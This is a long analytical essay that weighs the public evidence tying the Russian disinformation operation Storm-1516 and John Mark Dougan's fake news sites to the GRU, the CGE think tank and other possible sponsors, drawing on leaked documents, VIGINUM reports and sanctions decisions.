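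*Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, recounts that Daniel Gugger, who may be the most prolific spreader of Storm-1516 stories in German, later told the German broadcaster NDR that Machado sent him material. Gugger said nobody paid him to publish it. gnidaproject had traced other Storm-1516 stories on Gugger's Telegram channel to Simeon Boikov, the influencer in Sydney, and suspects that Gugger has several suppliers.

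The two Brazilians also show how misleading personal connections can be, since theirs could support a case for any of four sponsors. Machado conducted interviews for websites belonging to the Social Design Agency, the Presidential Administration's contractor. Leiroz sits on the board of the BRICS Journalists Association, which is linked to Prigozhin's network. He has also worked with Inforos, a news agency that Western governments and researchers have linked to the GRU. But the GRU unit behind Inforos is Unit 54777, which handles psychological operations, not Unit 29155.

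### The change in 2025

Soon after the period that VIGINUM studied, the websites changed again. gnidaproject reports that since 2025 Storm-1516 has mostly set up a throwaway website for each story and abandoned its large standing network of fake newspapers. Four false stories from early 2026 each had a site like this:

| Date | False story | Website |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February | The Armenian prime minister's wife had an affair with a Turkish actor | velvetnews.co.uk |
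| 19 March | A Hungarian opposition politician helped recruit Hungarians to fight for Ukraine | hirekhub24.hu |
| 23 March | Hungary's opposition leader insulted Donald Trump | euronews.us.com, a copy of Euronews |
| 28 March | A Hungarian opposition politician was involved in trafficking for Jeffrey Epstein | 24veritas.com |

The two large exceptions are the network of 100 fake news sites that the operators built for the German election of February 2025 and the at least 175 sites they built for Moldova's parliamentary election later that year. Only some of the Moldovan sites carried Storm-1516 stories, and others probably existed to amplify particular pro-Russian media. The German network belongs to the earlier period, since VIGINUM found that CopyCop's operators registered its domains between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025.

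gnidaproject considers Dougan one of Storm-1516's key contractors from at least late 2023 until late 2024, when he was responsible for the fake news sites. It found no clear evidence that he was involved in running the websites from 2025 onwards. He probably still helps to make the stories, since the narrator of one campaign clearly has his voice.

Other evidence complicates this finding. gnidaproject itself had tied a new group of sites to Dougan in 2025, in *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*. It also reports that on 16 December 2025, the day after the EU sanctioned him, he published an attack on the EU on "some of his fake media websites". He evidently still had websites, though Storm-1516 was not necessarily using them.

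French officials may also disagree with gnidaproject. In 2026 VIGINUM attributed the story about Macron and Epstein to Storm-1516 and CopyCop with high confidence. According to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *France Uncovers Russia-Linked Operation Falsely Tying Macron to Epstein*, Dougan maintains parts of CopyCop's infrastructure. This could be a new finding or a repeat of what VIGINUM said about him in 2025.

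Dougan may have continued despite the lack of clear evidence. The operators had been getting better at hiding since January 2024, and using a new site for every story leaves investigators with less to compare. By March 2025, CopyCop's operators had already registered at least seven domains that each served a single Storm-1516 story, including ensemble-24.fr. The move to single-use sites could therefore mean that someone else took over the websites, or that the same people extended a method they already used.

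The argument that the GRU funds Storm-1516 has relied heavily on payments and technical help to Dougan. If he ran the websites only until late 2024, that evidence mainly concerns 2023 and 2024, and attributing the Hungarian stories of 2026 to the GRU requires separate evidence. A GRU officer might have hired a replacement, or a contractor with a different sponsor might have taken over the websites.

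Dougan was probably a supplier and not the person in charge, because Storm-1516 continued after he apparently stopped running its websites. It kept producing stories in 2025 and 2026, and VIGINUM's deputy head told IRIS (2026), a French think tank, that the operation had interfered in France's municipal elections of March 2026. Someone else presumably decided to continue the work.

The new websites also make it harder to decide which stories belong to Storm-1516, because they share fewer servers and researchers have to rely more on a story's style and the accounts that spread it. gnidaproject describes several of the Hungarian stories as only "likely" the work of Storm-1516. It also found the same accounts promoting a graphic by Rybar about drones launched from Cuba, and a story that served the interests of the state arms company Rostec. Neither was a typical Storm-1516 story, so the accounts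 may be available to several Russian clients.

### From the operators to a sponsor

Technical evidence is good for identifying who runs a website and who works with whom. The evidence linking Dougan to the early CopyCop sites is strong, and the evidence of coordination with Project Lakhta is fairly strong.

This evidence is much less useful for finding out who pays. The known payments, such as Boikov's to @AlphaFox78, mostly lead to middlemen and do not show where the money originally came from.

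Decisions are even harder to trace. Investigators might learn from a server log when someone uploaded a story, but not whether an officer had approved it or could have stopped it. Better security and faster production could reflect help from an intelligence service or a larger budget from someone else.

The technical evidence includes links to the GRU, but also similar links to other Russian organizations. Several outside groups publish on CopyCop's websites, including Inforos and Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice. VIGINUM also found Storm-1516 stories on InfoBRICS, an outlet publicly attributed to the GRU, but other outlets that carried them have been attributed to the FSB and to the SVR, the foreign intelligence service. VIGINUM thinks most of this republication was opportunistic. An article on InfoBRICS is no better evidence of GRU control than articles on the other outlets are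 of FSB or SVR control.

Lakhta, Prigozhin's former network, has a more direct connection to Storm-1516 than the GRU does. VIGINUM found Lakhta's accounts posting new Storm-1516 stories and Storm-1516 promoting Lakhta's new websites. It found nothing comparable for the GRU's Unit 29155, such as a server, an account or a jointly run story. Based on websites, accounts and methods alone, Lakhta is at least as plausible a candidate as the GRU for who is behind Storm-1516, and probably a better one for who does the daily work.

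These two answers are compatible, because the GRU could have hired people from Lakhta after Prigozhin's death and left them to work with the accounts, outlets and techniques they already knew. The technical evidence would look much as it does now whether the GRU or the Presidential Administration had hired them.

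## Documents obtained from a European intelligence service

The first public evidence that a GRU officer had paid Dougan appeared on 23 October 2024, in an investigation by Catherine Belton for The Washington Post. Her main source was a set of more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained and shared with the newspaper. The documents mostly cover March 2021 to August 2024.

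Researchers already knew from DC Weekly's server that Dougan ran the site. The documents add information that could not be found on a server, such as who sent him money, whom he met and what these people asked him to do.

### Payments, meetings and instructions

According to the Post, the documents show payments from Khoroshenky directly to Dougan's bank account in Moscow, starting in April 2022. They also show frequent meetings between Khoroshenky, Dougan and Korovin.

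The Post does not give amounts, so it is hard to tell whether Khoroshenky was paying a salary or covering small bills. Dougan was not rich. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider based on Dougan's hacked messages, describes him applying for a Russian residence permit in July 2022, three months after the payments began. He had to show about $2,000 in the bank, and a friend sent him $840 towards it.

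Dougan also received money from Korovin's think tank, the CGE. Dozens of the documents show the CGE working with supposedly independent foreign journalists in Moscow and paying some of them. In March 2021 Korovin described himself and Dougan as "one team" and promised as much support as possible. Khoroshenky was the CGE's deputy director under his cover name, so his payments could have come from the GRU's budget or from the think tank's.

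The clearest example of tasking is the instructions Khoroshenky sent Korovin on how Dougan and the other journalists should cover the war. He once demanded that they report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and promised that "we will give bonuses to everyone". This order was for ordinary war propaganda, not the staged videos that Storm-1516 is known for.

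Korovin and Khoroshenky also had personal leverage over Dougan. They backed his application for Russian citizenship while reminding him that he had few alternatives, since he faced criminal charges in the United States. At one point he grew frustrated and threatened to ask the Chinese embassy for help. He became a Russian citizen in the summer of 2023.

Korovin also influenced what Dougan worked on. In the first weeks of the invasion, Dougan wanted to use his Marine background to train Russian soldiers. Korovin told him he would do more for "our victory" by promoting his false report about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Unit 29155's hackers had been spreading similar stories for years. This overlap is only weak evidence for the claim about Khoroshenky's employer, because the Russian government was using the same story to justify the war.

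The reported documents contain much less about Storm-1516. In mid-2023 Dougan told Korovin that DC Weekly was getting hundreds of thousands of views a month, and that October he boasted to Korovin about how widely other outlets had picked up the Cartier story. Sharing results in this way is a form of coordination. The Post does not report any document in which Khoroshenky ordered, approved or rejected the Cartier story or any other Storm-1516 story.

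The Post's article discusses Dougan and his network of websites but does not mention Storm-1516 by name. Other writers have since connected its findings to Storm-1516, sometimes in stronger terms than the article supports. VIGINUM cites the documents for the accusation that Khoroshenky had financed and coordinated Storm-1516's operations since they began, and says the three men met to coordinate them. The Post reported only that they met often. The first payments came 16 months before the first known Storm-1516 story, so Khoroshenky was at first paying for something else.

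### Korovin's letter to the Defence Ministry

One of the earliest documents is a letter that Korovin wrote to Russia's Ministry of Defence in June 2019. He proposed that his think tank organise "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory", and argued that only such wars could give Russia full strategic parity with its rivals.

Korovin sought support from the Defence Ministry, which includes the GRU, almost three years before Khoroshenky's first known payment to Dougan. The letter is only an offer, and the Post does not report a reply. However, a document from 2022 describes Dugin's Eurasia movement as actively cooperating with the ministry. Dugin denies any official partnership.

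If the ministry did accept, the idea for the work came from the think tank, and the ministry may have left the think tank to decide most of the details. An agency is likely to supervise people more closely when it designs an operation itself and hires them to carry it out.

### The AI server

In the spring of 2024, Dougan lost the Chicago Chronicle's domain, had to find a new one for DC Weekly, and had difficulty using the Western AI systems that produced his articles. According to VIGINUM's summary of the documents, Western hosting companies had blocked the domains.

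Dougan asked Korovin for money to build a powerful server that could generate the content itself. The server started work that summer, and Dougan used it to add more websites and bring back one of the blocked domains. "We will not be beaten," Khoroshenky told Korovin afterwards.

No outside company can cut off the owner of such a server. gnidaproject suggests in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that the group may have run an open-source language model on the server, which is a model anyone can download and use on their own machine. Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Post that Dougan was also less likely to be caught if he did more of the work in-house.

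The Post calls the server "GRU-facilitated". Its evidence is that Dougan asked Korovin for the money, that Khoroshenky made some of his payments after the trouble with Western AI began, and that he celebrated when the server was running. Khoroshenky therefore probably helped pay for the server, although the article does not quote a document that directly confirms this. Two months later, the US Treasury explicitly alleged that he had.

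Dougan's surge of new fake newspapers began in January 2024, months before the new server was ready. The Post links the server to a sharp increase in output and websites, which may overstate the server's effect.

The network's audience also probably grew less than it first appears. NewsGuard told the Post that the network's reach had grown from 37.7 million views in May to 64 million in October. The Post also gives 64 million as the total since September 2023, so both numbers are probably running totals. If so, monthly views rose from between 4 and 5 million before May to just over 5 million afterwards, a modest rise for the final months of an American presidential campaign.

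The Post cites the documents in its opening sentence for the claim that Dougan was working directly with the GRU to produce deepfakes about Kamala Harris's campaign. The rest of the article uses the documents for details of the payments and the server, but most of its evidence about the fakes comes from Microsoft and NewsGuard. One of the fakes was an August 2024 recording in which Barack Obama seemed to implicate Democrats in an attempt to kill Donald Trump.

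NewsGuard's evidence about a video accusing Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of abusing a student came partly from a podcast. Eleven days before the video appeared, Dougan had gone on the podcast with an anonymous man who made a similar but separate accusation. This is reasonable evidence against Dougan, but it does not show that anyone at the GRU knew about the video in advance.

### Denials

Dougan told the Post by telephone that he was not behind DC Weekly and did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky. He said that "no one sends me money for anything". He later said that he worked as an IT consultant for an American company and that the documents must be fabrications. He added that if the sites were his, he would only be "fighting fire with fire".

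Korovin said he was an academic interested only in ideas, and that most of the claims seemed "absurd and ridiculous". Dugin called any suggestion of a link to the GRU completely unjustified. Khoroshenky did not reply.

Dougan did know Korovin, so at least one of his statements was false. gnidaproject found a photograph of the two together at a 2021 party to present the Fidel Castro Foundation. At a conference that October, where Dougan was taking pictures, Korovin called him "our photographer". gnidaproject's evidence is useful here because it had been very sceptical of Korovin's involvement until it read the Post's article. It also noticed what looks like a copy of that article in the background at the foundation's 2024 annual meeting, which Korovin attended.

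Dougan's private reaction also differed from his public one. According to Lyndell, he sent the article to all his friends and wrote that he loved the photo. He became convinced that Mike Jones, a former friend whose website he had hosted, had leaked the information, and he considered suing Jones. He would have had little reason to look for a leaker if he believed the documents were forgeries.

This evidence leaves Dougan's denial with very little credibility, but it does not show whether each payment took place or who Khoroshenky was working for when he made it.

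### Who is Khoroshenky?

The documents' evidence for GRU involvement depends mostly on Khoroshenky being a GRU officer. Without him, they would describe a nationalist think tank in Moscow paying an American propagandist.

The documents refer to him only as Khoroshevsky. The Post says the documents show he is a senior figure in military intelligence but does not quote the relevant passage. Two European security officials, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that his real name was Khoroshenky and that he served in Unit 29155.

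Other writers soon overlooked this distinction. *Yury Khoroshenky*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Encyc, quotes an article that The Verge published a day after the Post's. The article cites the documents themselves as showing that Khoroshevsky was an officer in Unit 29155.

In 2025, VIGINUM tried to check his identity using public sources, starting with the programme of a conference that Moscow State Linguistic University held in October 2022. The programme listed a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshevsky as deputy director of both the CGE and the Eurasian Economic Club, a business group with links to Dugin. Dougan and Korovin took part in the same conference.

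This shows that the name and job title were in use two years before the Post's article, in connection with the people the documents describe. It does not establish that the man worked for the GRU or even attended the conference. gnidaproject looked for him in the available recordings and found only a name sign on the table, next to Korovin. An older version of the club's website named two board members, and he was not one of them. An undercover officer might well avoid cameras, but he could also have missed the conference for an ordinary reason.

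VIGINUM then searched for his first name and patronymic (a middle name formed from the father's first name) together with the surname Khoroshenky. Publicly available leaked data suggested that there was a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky, born in 1978.

VIGINUM had to assume that this was the same man, and that he had kept his real first name and patronymic when he took a cover name. The match is fairly good evidence for both assumptions, because the surname came from the officials and the patronymic from the conference programme. If the officials had got the surname wrong, VIGINUM would have been unlikely to find someone with that surname and the right patronymic, since neither is common.

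The leaked data gave Khoroshenky's address as 76B Khoroshevskoye Highway in Moscow, which is the headquarters of the GRU. The obvious explanation is that he worked there and carelessly gave his office address, but VIGINUM said it could not be certain that he had made such a mistake. The entry could also be an error or a deliberate falsehood by someone else. The highway's name is almost identical to his alleged cover name, so he may have borrowed it, but that is a guess.

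Together, the three steps make it likely that the CGE's deputy director was a GRU officer called Khoroshenky. They are not a fully independent check, because VIGINUM needed the surname from the officials for its search. The European service might have found him in the same leaked data, in which case VIGINUM only repeated the service's identification.

The address also does not show which unit he belonged to, because it is the headquarters of the whole GRU. The claim that he belonged to Unit 29155 still depends on the two anonymous officials.

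### How Bellingcat used the same address

This address had also appeared in a 2018 investigation by the research group Bellingcat, which concluded that "Alexander Petrov", one of the two men whom Britain accused of poisoning Sergei Skripal, was Alexander Mishkin, a military doctor working for the GRU. Bellingcat found that Mishkin's registered address had once been 76B Khoroshevskoye Highway.

But Bellingcat had much more evidence than VIGINUM did. British police had published Petrov's photograph, and Petrov and Mishkin had the same first name, patronymic and date of birth. Bellingcat also obtained a scan of Mishkin's passport and heard from people who knew him. The address helped confirm that Mishkin worked for the GRU, while the other evidence showed that he and Petrov were the same person.

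VIGINUM's report gives no photograph or date of birth for Khoroshevsky to compare with Khoroshenky's. VIGINUM uses the same kind of reasoning as Bellingcat, but with fewer independent details that could reveal a wrong identification.

### Why VIGINUM could not confirm his role

VIGINUM did not say why it could not confirm that Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 was directly involved in running Storm-1516, but the limits of its evidence are enough to explain its caution.

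VIGINUM's own research covered Khoroshenky's identity and contacts. The conference programme linked him to Korovin and Dougan, and the address linked him to the GRU, but none of this showed him doing anything for Storm-1516. VIGINUM cited the Post for the payments and meetings. It would have needed something like a bank record, a message about a particular story, or an account he controlled to confirm his involvement independently.

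Encyc records that in May 2025 the security newsletter Risky.Biz cited VIGINUM as saying Khoroshenky was the central figure in Storm-1516's activity. VIGINUM had written only that he was "publicly accused" of financing and coordinating it. Citing both VIGINUM and the Post for Khoroshenky's role counts the same documents twice.

### How far to trust the documents

Nobody has publicly identified the service that supplied the documents. The Post says the service shared them to show the extent of Russian interference through Dougan. The article came out 13 days before the American presidential election.

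A service with that aim would have more reason to choose documents about Dougan and the people directing him than correspondence with the actors in the videos, Prigozhin's former employees or the Presidential Administration, even if it had any. So the documents could all be genuine and still give a misleading impression of how much of Storm-1516 the GRU paid for. Outsiders also cannot tell what share of the service's material the 150 documents represent.

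The public also cannot examine the originals. The Post quotes short phrases from them and does not explain how the service got them or how anyone tested their authenticity. Some passages read like extracts from chats or recorded conversations. A reader cannot check the translation, see a remark in context, or find out whose name was on the bank transfers.

Forgery nevertheless seems unlikely. The documents fit much other evidence, though a well-informed forger could have known some of it. Linvill and Warren had tied Dougan to DC Weekly in December 2023, the New York Times had reported in May 2024 that the CGE was involved in Storm-1516, and the conference programme was two years old. VIGINUM also cites a 2024 report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service for the claim that Korovin had funded foreign journalists since 2022. The Estonian report is useful support unless Estonia supplied the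 Post's documents or relied on the same material.

The best corroboration came in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock reports that the data includes proof of payment for the fake websites, which Khoroshevsky regularly sent to Dougan in 2022 and 2023. This matches the Post's account of who paid and roughly when. The data is much weaker evidence that Khoroshevsky belonged to the GRU, for which Hock relies on earlier media reports.

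Even if the documents are genuine, their dates limit what they can prove. They mainly cover 41 months, about 29 of which came before the first known Storm-1516 story, in August 2023. Of the 77 operations that VIGINUM studied, 29 took place after August 2024, outside that period, including most of those aimed at the German election. The documents are therefore most informative about Storm-1516's first year, when Dougan's websites were central to it. In 2026 gnidaproject still described the GRU's exact role in the operation as "not entirely clear".

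## What governments have formally stated

In the 14 months after The Washington Post's article, the United States, France, Britain, Germany and the EU all made formal statements about Storm-1516 or the people around it. They blamed different people for different things, and some did not mention the GRU, though press reports often treat the statements as a single accusation against the agency.

| Date | Who made the statement | Main accusation | Role of the GRU |
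|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2024 | US intelligence agencies and the FBI | "Russian influence actors" made particular videos | No mention |
| 31 December 2024 | US Treasury | The CGE made deepfakes and ran fake news websites | Directed and funded the CGE |
| 6 May 2025 | French Foreign Ministry | Russia created Storm-1516 and uses it against the West | No mention |
| 12 December 2025 | German Foreign Office | Russia used Storm-1516 to interfere in an election, with the CGE behind the campaign | Supported the CGE |
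| 15 December 2025 | Council of the EU | Dougan took part in Russian information manipulation | "Reports" link Dougan's activities to it |

### The American statements

In the last two weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, American intelligence officials and the FBI attributed individual videos to Russia within days of their release. On 25 October they blamed "Russian influence actors" for a video of someone tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. On 1 November they used the same phrase about a video that supposedly showed Haitians voting illegally in Georgia, which @AlphaFox78 had posted for $100.

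The US agencies did not say which Russian agency was responsible. They wanted to tell voters that the videos were fake, and they could do that without knowing the sponsor. They also based their judgement about the Haitian video partly on Russian actors' past activity, which rarely points to one agency.

On 31 December 2024, the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on the CGE and its director, Korovin, in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. The Treasury alleged that the think tank had used AI to produce disinformation "at the direction of, and with financial support from, the GRU".

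The Treasury also said the money helped to build and maintain the AI server, keep at least 100 websites running, and pay the rent on the apartment that housed the server. It said the payments went to the CGE and "a network of U.S.-based facilitators", and that Korovin helped to coordinate them.

All of these are costs of running websites. The Treasury separately accused the CGE of subsidising deepfakes about election candidates, but it did not list the deepfakes among the things the GRU's money bought. It also did not mention Storm-1516's other expenses, such as actors and influencers.

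The Treasury's allegation about tasking is stronger than anything in the Post's account of the documents. It said that since at least 2024 a GRU officer also affiliated with the CGE had directed Korovin and other staff to carry out influence operations against the American election. The Post had quoted orders about war propaganda, but none about a particular fake. The Treasury gave no example of the GRU exercising control, such as rejecting a story.

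The Treasury did not name Storm-1516, Dougan, Unit 29155 or Khoroshenky. Readers have identified them by comparing its description with other sources, mainly the Post's article from ten weeks earlier:

- The officer affiliated with the CGE sounds like Khoroshenky, the think tank's deputy director.
- The Treasury said CGE staff worked directly with a GRU unit that oversees sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare against the West. This fits Unit 29155 better than any other GRU unit that governments have described in public.
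- The server and the websites match Dougan's.

These identifications are probably all correct. Connecting them to Storm-1516 requires further evidence, because CopyCop's websites were only one of that operation's channels. The best evidence is a manipulated video that the CGE allegedly used to make baseless accusations about a vice-presidential candidate. This was presumably the video accusing Tim Walz of abusing a student, which researchers had attributed to Storm-1516.

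If so, the US government has accused the GRU of directing the organisation behind at least one Storm-1516 story. Its allegations concern the American election, but most of Storm-1516's early work was about Ukraine. The Treasury did not allege that the same officer also directed that work, though that would be a reasonable guess.

### France's silence about the GRU

In a statement on 6 May 2025, the French Foreign Ministry stated as fact that Russia had created Storm-1516 for its information war. It was much less definite about the people involved, saying that the group was "reportedly linked" to a network of people and organisations in Russia, some of them close to the government, and that this "suggests" close links with Russia's propaganda machine.

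The ministry did not mention the GRU, although VIGINUM's accompanying report discussed Khoroshenky at some length. The full French text, which the SGDSN published, described Storm-1516's activities as potentially coordinated by a Russian intelligence service.

The omission was probably deliberate. Only a week earlier, France had publicly blamed the GRU for attacks by the hacking group APT28. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) also named another Russian agency, the FSB, and accused Unit 61240 of its 16th Centre of targeting email accounts at the Ministry for the Armed Forces since 2017.

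France names agencies, and even units, when it is ready to. The simplest explanation for its caution about Storm-1516 is that in May 2025 officials were not sure enough of the GRU's role. Alternatively, they may have been protecting a source, or the ministry may not have wanted to claim more than VIGINUM could support with public evidence.

France also separates analysing an operation from accusing a government. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker said that VIGINUM analyses how an operation works, and that this process leads to attribution to a foreign power only in some cases. In 2025, VIGINUM concluded that Storm-1516's activities met the criteria for foreign digital interference. That finding requires a foreign actor, but VIGINUM does not have to identify the agency that gave the orders.

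The main reason to think that VIGINUM has since changed its position is a sentence in *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, an April 2026 article in The Economist. It states that the fake story about Macron and Epstein was, "according to Viginum", part of a campaign "run by the GRU". VIGINUM may have told the magazine that the GRU runs Storm-1516, or it may only have attributed the story to Storm-1516, with the journalist adding the GRU as background.

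Other French comments from 2026 were more cautious. In February, a government source told Reuters that VIGINUM had detected an operation whose tactics resembled those of Storm-1516 (Irish and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says*). The article described Storm-1516 as a pro-Russia group. In June, VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, also called it "pro-Russian" in an interview and did not mention the GRU (Pédech, 2026, *Ingérences numériques étrangères*).

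Dhiver also said that VIGINUM's open-source methods could not identify a possible sponsor of Rokh Solis, an unrelated operation that VIGINUM had traced to Israel. The same limit would apply to Storm-1516 unless another French service had given VIGINUM intelligence about it. That could have happened by 2026, but one ambiguous sentence in a magazine is not enough to count France among the governments that have formally blamed the GRU.

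### What Germany accused the GRU of

Germany's statement of 12 December 2025 is the hardest to interpret because news reports of the same press conference describe different accusations. Martin Giese, a Foreign Office spokesman, said Germany had summoned the Russian ambassador over a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024 and Storm-1516's interference in the federal election of February 2025.

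According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025), Giese said investigators believed the GRU had tried to influence the election. Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that Germany had clear evidence of the GRU's involvement in both the cyberattack and the election interference. But according to the German broadcaster DW, Giese blamed the GRU for the cyberattack and Russia for the election interference.

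The direct quotations support DW. In the AFP report carried by The Moscow Times, Giese said of the cyberattack that the "GRU bears responsibility for this attack". He then said that "Russia, through the Storm 1516 campaign, sought to influence and destabilize" the election. Arab News' *Germany blames Russia for cyberattack on air safety, election interference* and Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat* also report that he blamed the GRU for the cyberattack and then Russia for the election interference. Giese had just blamed the GRU directly for the cyberattack, so he could easily have blamed it for the election interference too.

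He mentioned the GRU again when he explained who was behind Storm-1516. According to commonspace.eu's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaign*, he said there was reliable information that the CGE was behind the campaign and that Russian military intelligence supported the CGE. Online.UA's *Germany accuses Russia of large-scale cyberattack and disinformation campaign* also includes a second group with GRU support.

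Germany formally blamed Russia for the campaign to influence the election and described the GRU as a supporter of the organisation that ran it. Insurance Journal's description of this as GRU "involvement" is fair, but the claim that the GRU itself tried to influence the election goes further than what Giese said.

Germany's word "support" is weaker than the Treasury's "direction". "Support" could mean money, information or protection, and it does not imply that the GRU chose the stories. But Germany explicitly connected Storm-1516, the CGE and the GRU, while readers of the Treasury's announcement had to infer the connection to Storm-1516.

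Germany also went further than VIGINUM, which seven months earlier could not confirm that the CGE was directly involved. German intelligence may have learned more by December, or Giese may have been simplifying a campaign with several contractors. His statement was imprecise about at least the start date, which commonspace.eu and DW both give as 2024, several months after the campaign began.

Giese gave few details of the evidence. He said that Germany had completed two national attribution procedures ("methods" in Online.UA's translation). According to commonspace.eu, he called the evidence "absolutely irrefutable". Arab News quotes him as saying that the intelligence services had identified the "handwriting" behind the activity, by which he may just have meant a recognisable method.

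Insurance Journal also reports a separate briefing on ten cases, only some of which had direct links to the GRU. The evidence included financial transactions and communications, which are the kind of evidence that could show that the GRU supports the CGE. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was among the cases with a direct link.

### Russia's denials

Russia's embassy in Berlin did not immediately respond to the German accusations, according to *Berlin summons Russian ambassador over increase in hybrid attacks* (2025), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. The Kremlin had previously dismissed European allegations of a Russian sabotage or hybrid campaign as wholly unsubstantiated.

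This general denial covers everything from arson to fake videos. It does not explain why a man using the name Khoroshevsky was paying Dougan, or who paid for the server. The Russian government also denied poisoning Sergei Skripal, despite very strong evidence. It would probably deny controlling Storm-1516 whether or not the accusation was true, so its denial is weak evidence either way.

### The EU's case against Dougan

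The EU had already sanctioned Unit 29155 in December 2024, two weeks before the Treasury acted against the CGE. The Record's *EU issues first-ever sanctions over ‘Russian hybrid threats’* reported that the unit was on the first list of people and organisations under a new sanctions programme for Russian hybrid threats. Agence Europe's *Hybrid threats* listed assassinations abroad and destabilising activities among the reasons.

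A year later, three days after Germany's statement, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (Council of the European Union, 2025) added twelve people to the list, including Dougan and three officers of Unit 29155, and gave reasons for each.

In its reasons for listing Dougan, the Council wrote that he is "publicly accused" of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516. It added that reports from Western authorities and independent investigators "link" his activities to the GRU and the CGE, "suggesting he receives Russian support and direction". The Council did not itself state that the GRU had paid or instructed him. Its legal conclusion was that Dougan was responsible for, or had supported or benefited from, actions attributable to the Russian government.

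By contrast, the Council stated plainly that the three officers, Vladislav Borovkov, Denis Denisenko and Dmitry Goloshubov, belonged to Unit 29155 and its hacking group, Cadet Blizzard. It held them responsible for cyberattacks on Ukrainian government organisations between December 2020 and August 2024. It also listed each as "associated with the entity GRU Unit 29155".

Dougan's entry has no such phrase. The omission is only weak evidence that the Council doubted he worked with the unit, because his part in information manipulation was enough to list him. Khoroshenky and Korovin were not among the twelve.

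The listing also adds little independent evidence about the GRU. The "Western authorities" it mentions presumably include the US Treasury and VIGINUM, and the "independent investigative sources" probably include the Post, which VIGINUM relied on for information about the payments.

On 9 December 2025, Britain sanctioned the CGE think tank and accused senior figures there of involvement in Storm-1516. It had sanctioned Unit 29155 separately earlier that year.

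### What a sanctions listing must prove

An EU listing freezes a person's assets and bars EU citizens and companies from giving them money, as Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation* explains. By 2026 the programme covered 69 people and 19 organisations. American sanctions have similar effects. The U.S. Treasury says they are meant to change behaviour rather than to punish, and it can remove people from the list.

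Governments can impose sanctions without a trial and on less evidence than a conviction would need, because sanctions are not a criminal punishment. US officials need reason to believe that someone meets the legal criteria, and British ministers need reasonable grounds to suspect it. The Council of the EU has to give specific reasons and, if the person challenges the listing in court, show that it had a sufficiently solid factual basis. EU judges accept press articles as evidence, which helps to explain how the Council could base Dougan's listing partly on public accusations.

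Sanctions criteria can also be much broader than the public accusation. The Treasury listed the CGE under four legal authorities, one of which covers anyone who engaged in, sponsored, concealed or was otherwise complicit in foreign interference in American elections.

The other three cover organisations that the GRU owns or controls, as well as those that have acted for it, directly or indirectly, or claimed to. A contractor could qualify by doing a single job for the GRU, so the Treasury did not have to decide whether the GRU controlled the CGE.

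The Treasury sanctioned Korovin on narrower legal grounds, for interfering in the election and for leading the CGE. Neither ground required proof that he personally worked for the GRU, although the Treasury alleged that a GRU officer had directed him.

A sanctions listing still deserves more weight than an anonymous briefing to a newspaper, because officials have to compile evidence for it and may have to defend it in court. In the United States, the government can show judges classified material that the listed person never sees. But a court would examine whether the decision was lawful and had enough support, and could uphold it without settling exactly what the GRU did.

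### Why governments withhold the intelligence

Le Rubicon's *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (2025) describes public attribution as a government's decision to communicate an internal judgement about who was responsible. The judgement rests at least partly on intelligence the government collected or received from others.

Publishing that intelligence can reveal how it was obtained. If Germany released a message between a GRU officer and Korovin, the GRU might work out which phone or account Germany could read and stop using it. It might also identify the person who had passed the message on. If the intelligence came from an ally, that ally normally has to agree before anyone publishes it.

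Governments can also achieve much of what they want by stating a conclusion without publishing the evidence. American officials could still warn voters about a fake video, and Germany could still summon an ambassador. Neither government had much reason to expose a source just to satisfy outside researchers.

The public therefore has to decide how far to trust the officials. A false accusation could embarrass Germany, which gives its officials a reason to be careful, but the risk is limited because Russia would find it hard to disprove a claim as vague as "support" for a think tank. Governments can also be confident and wrong, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

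It is also unclear how many independent sources the governments had between them. The European service that gave its documents to the Post could also have given them to the American and German governments. If it did, the American and German statements would show that two more governments found the documents credible, but would not be separate evidence of the payments.

The Treasury mentioned facilitators in the United States, although Dougan lived in Moscow, and Giese referred to a second group with GRU support. These details suggest that the governments had other material, but neither has published the evidence for these claims.

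## What Bloomberg and Ukrainian officials reported in April 2026

In late April 2026 Bloomberg published a long investigation of Storm-1516 by Stephanie Baker, an investigative reporter, and Priyanjana Bengani, a data journalist. They counted the operation's false stories using public posts. They also reported what Western and Ukrainian officials had told them about who is behind the operation, which readers cannot check.

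The officials gave more detail than most of the formal government statements of 2024 and 2025, naming a GRU unit, its commander, an officer and a senior Kremlin official. The count is separate evidence, so a careful count does not make their claims more likely to be true.

### More than 190 stories

Bloomberg identified more than 190 fabricated stories that had appeared since August 2023, according to Meduza. Over 40% targeted Ukraine, and about a third concerned elections in other countries. Many were about Zelensky personally. In one, he held a Russian passport and owned a Moscow apartment. In another, presented as a BBC report, someone had spotted a stolen Cézanne in his office.

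*The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg podcast episode with Baker, lists the stories' common features: a pro-Kremlin message, a supposed whistleblower or fake news site, and sources that nobody could verify. Many also contained small mistakes. A video claiming that Zelensky's wife had bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million came with a misspelled invoice and showed signs of AI generation. Bugatti denied the sale.

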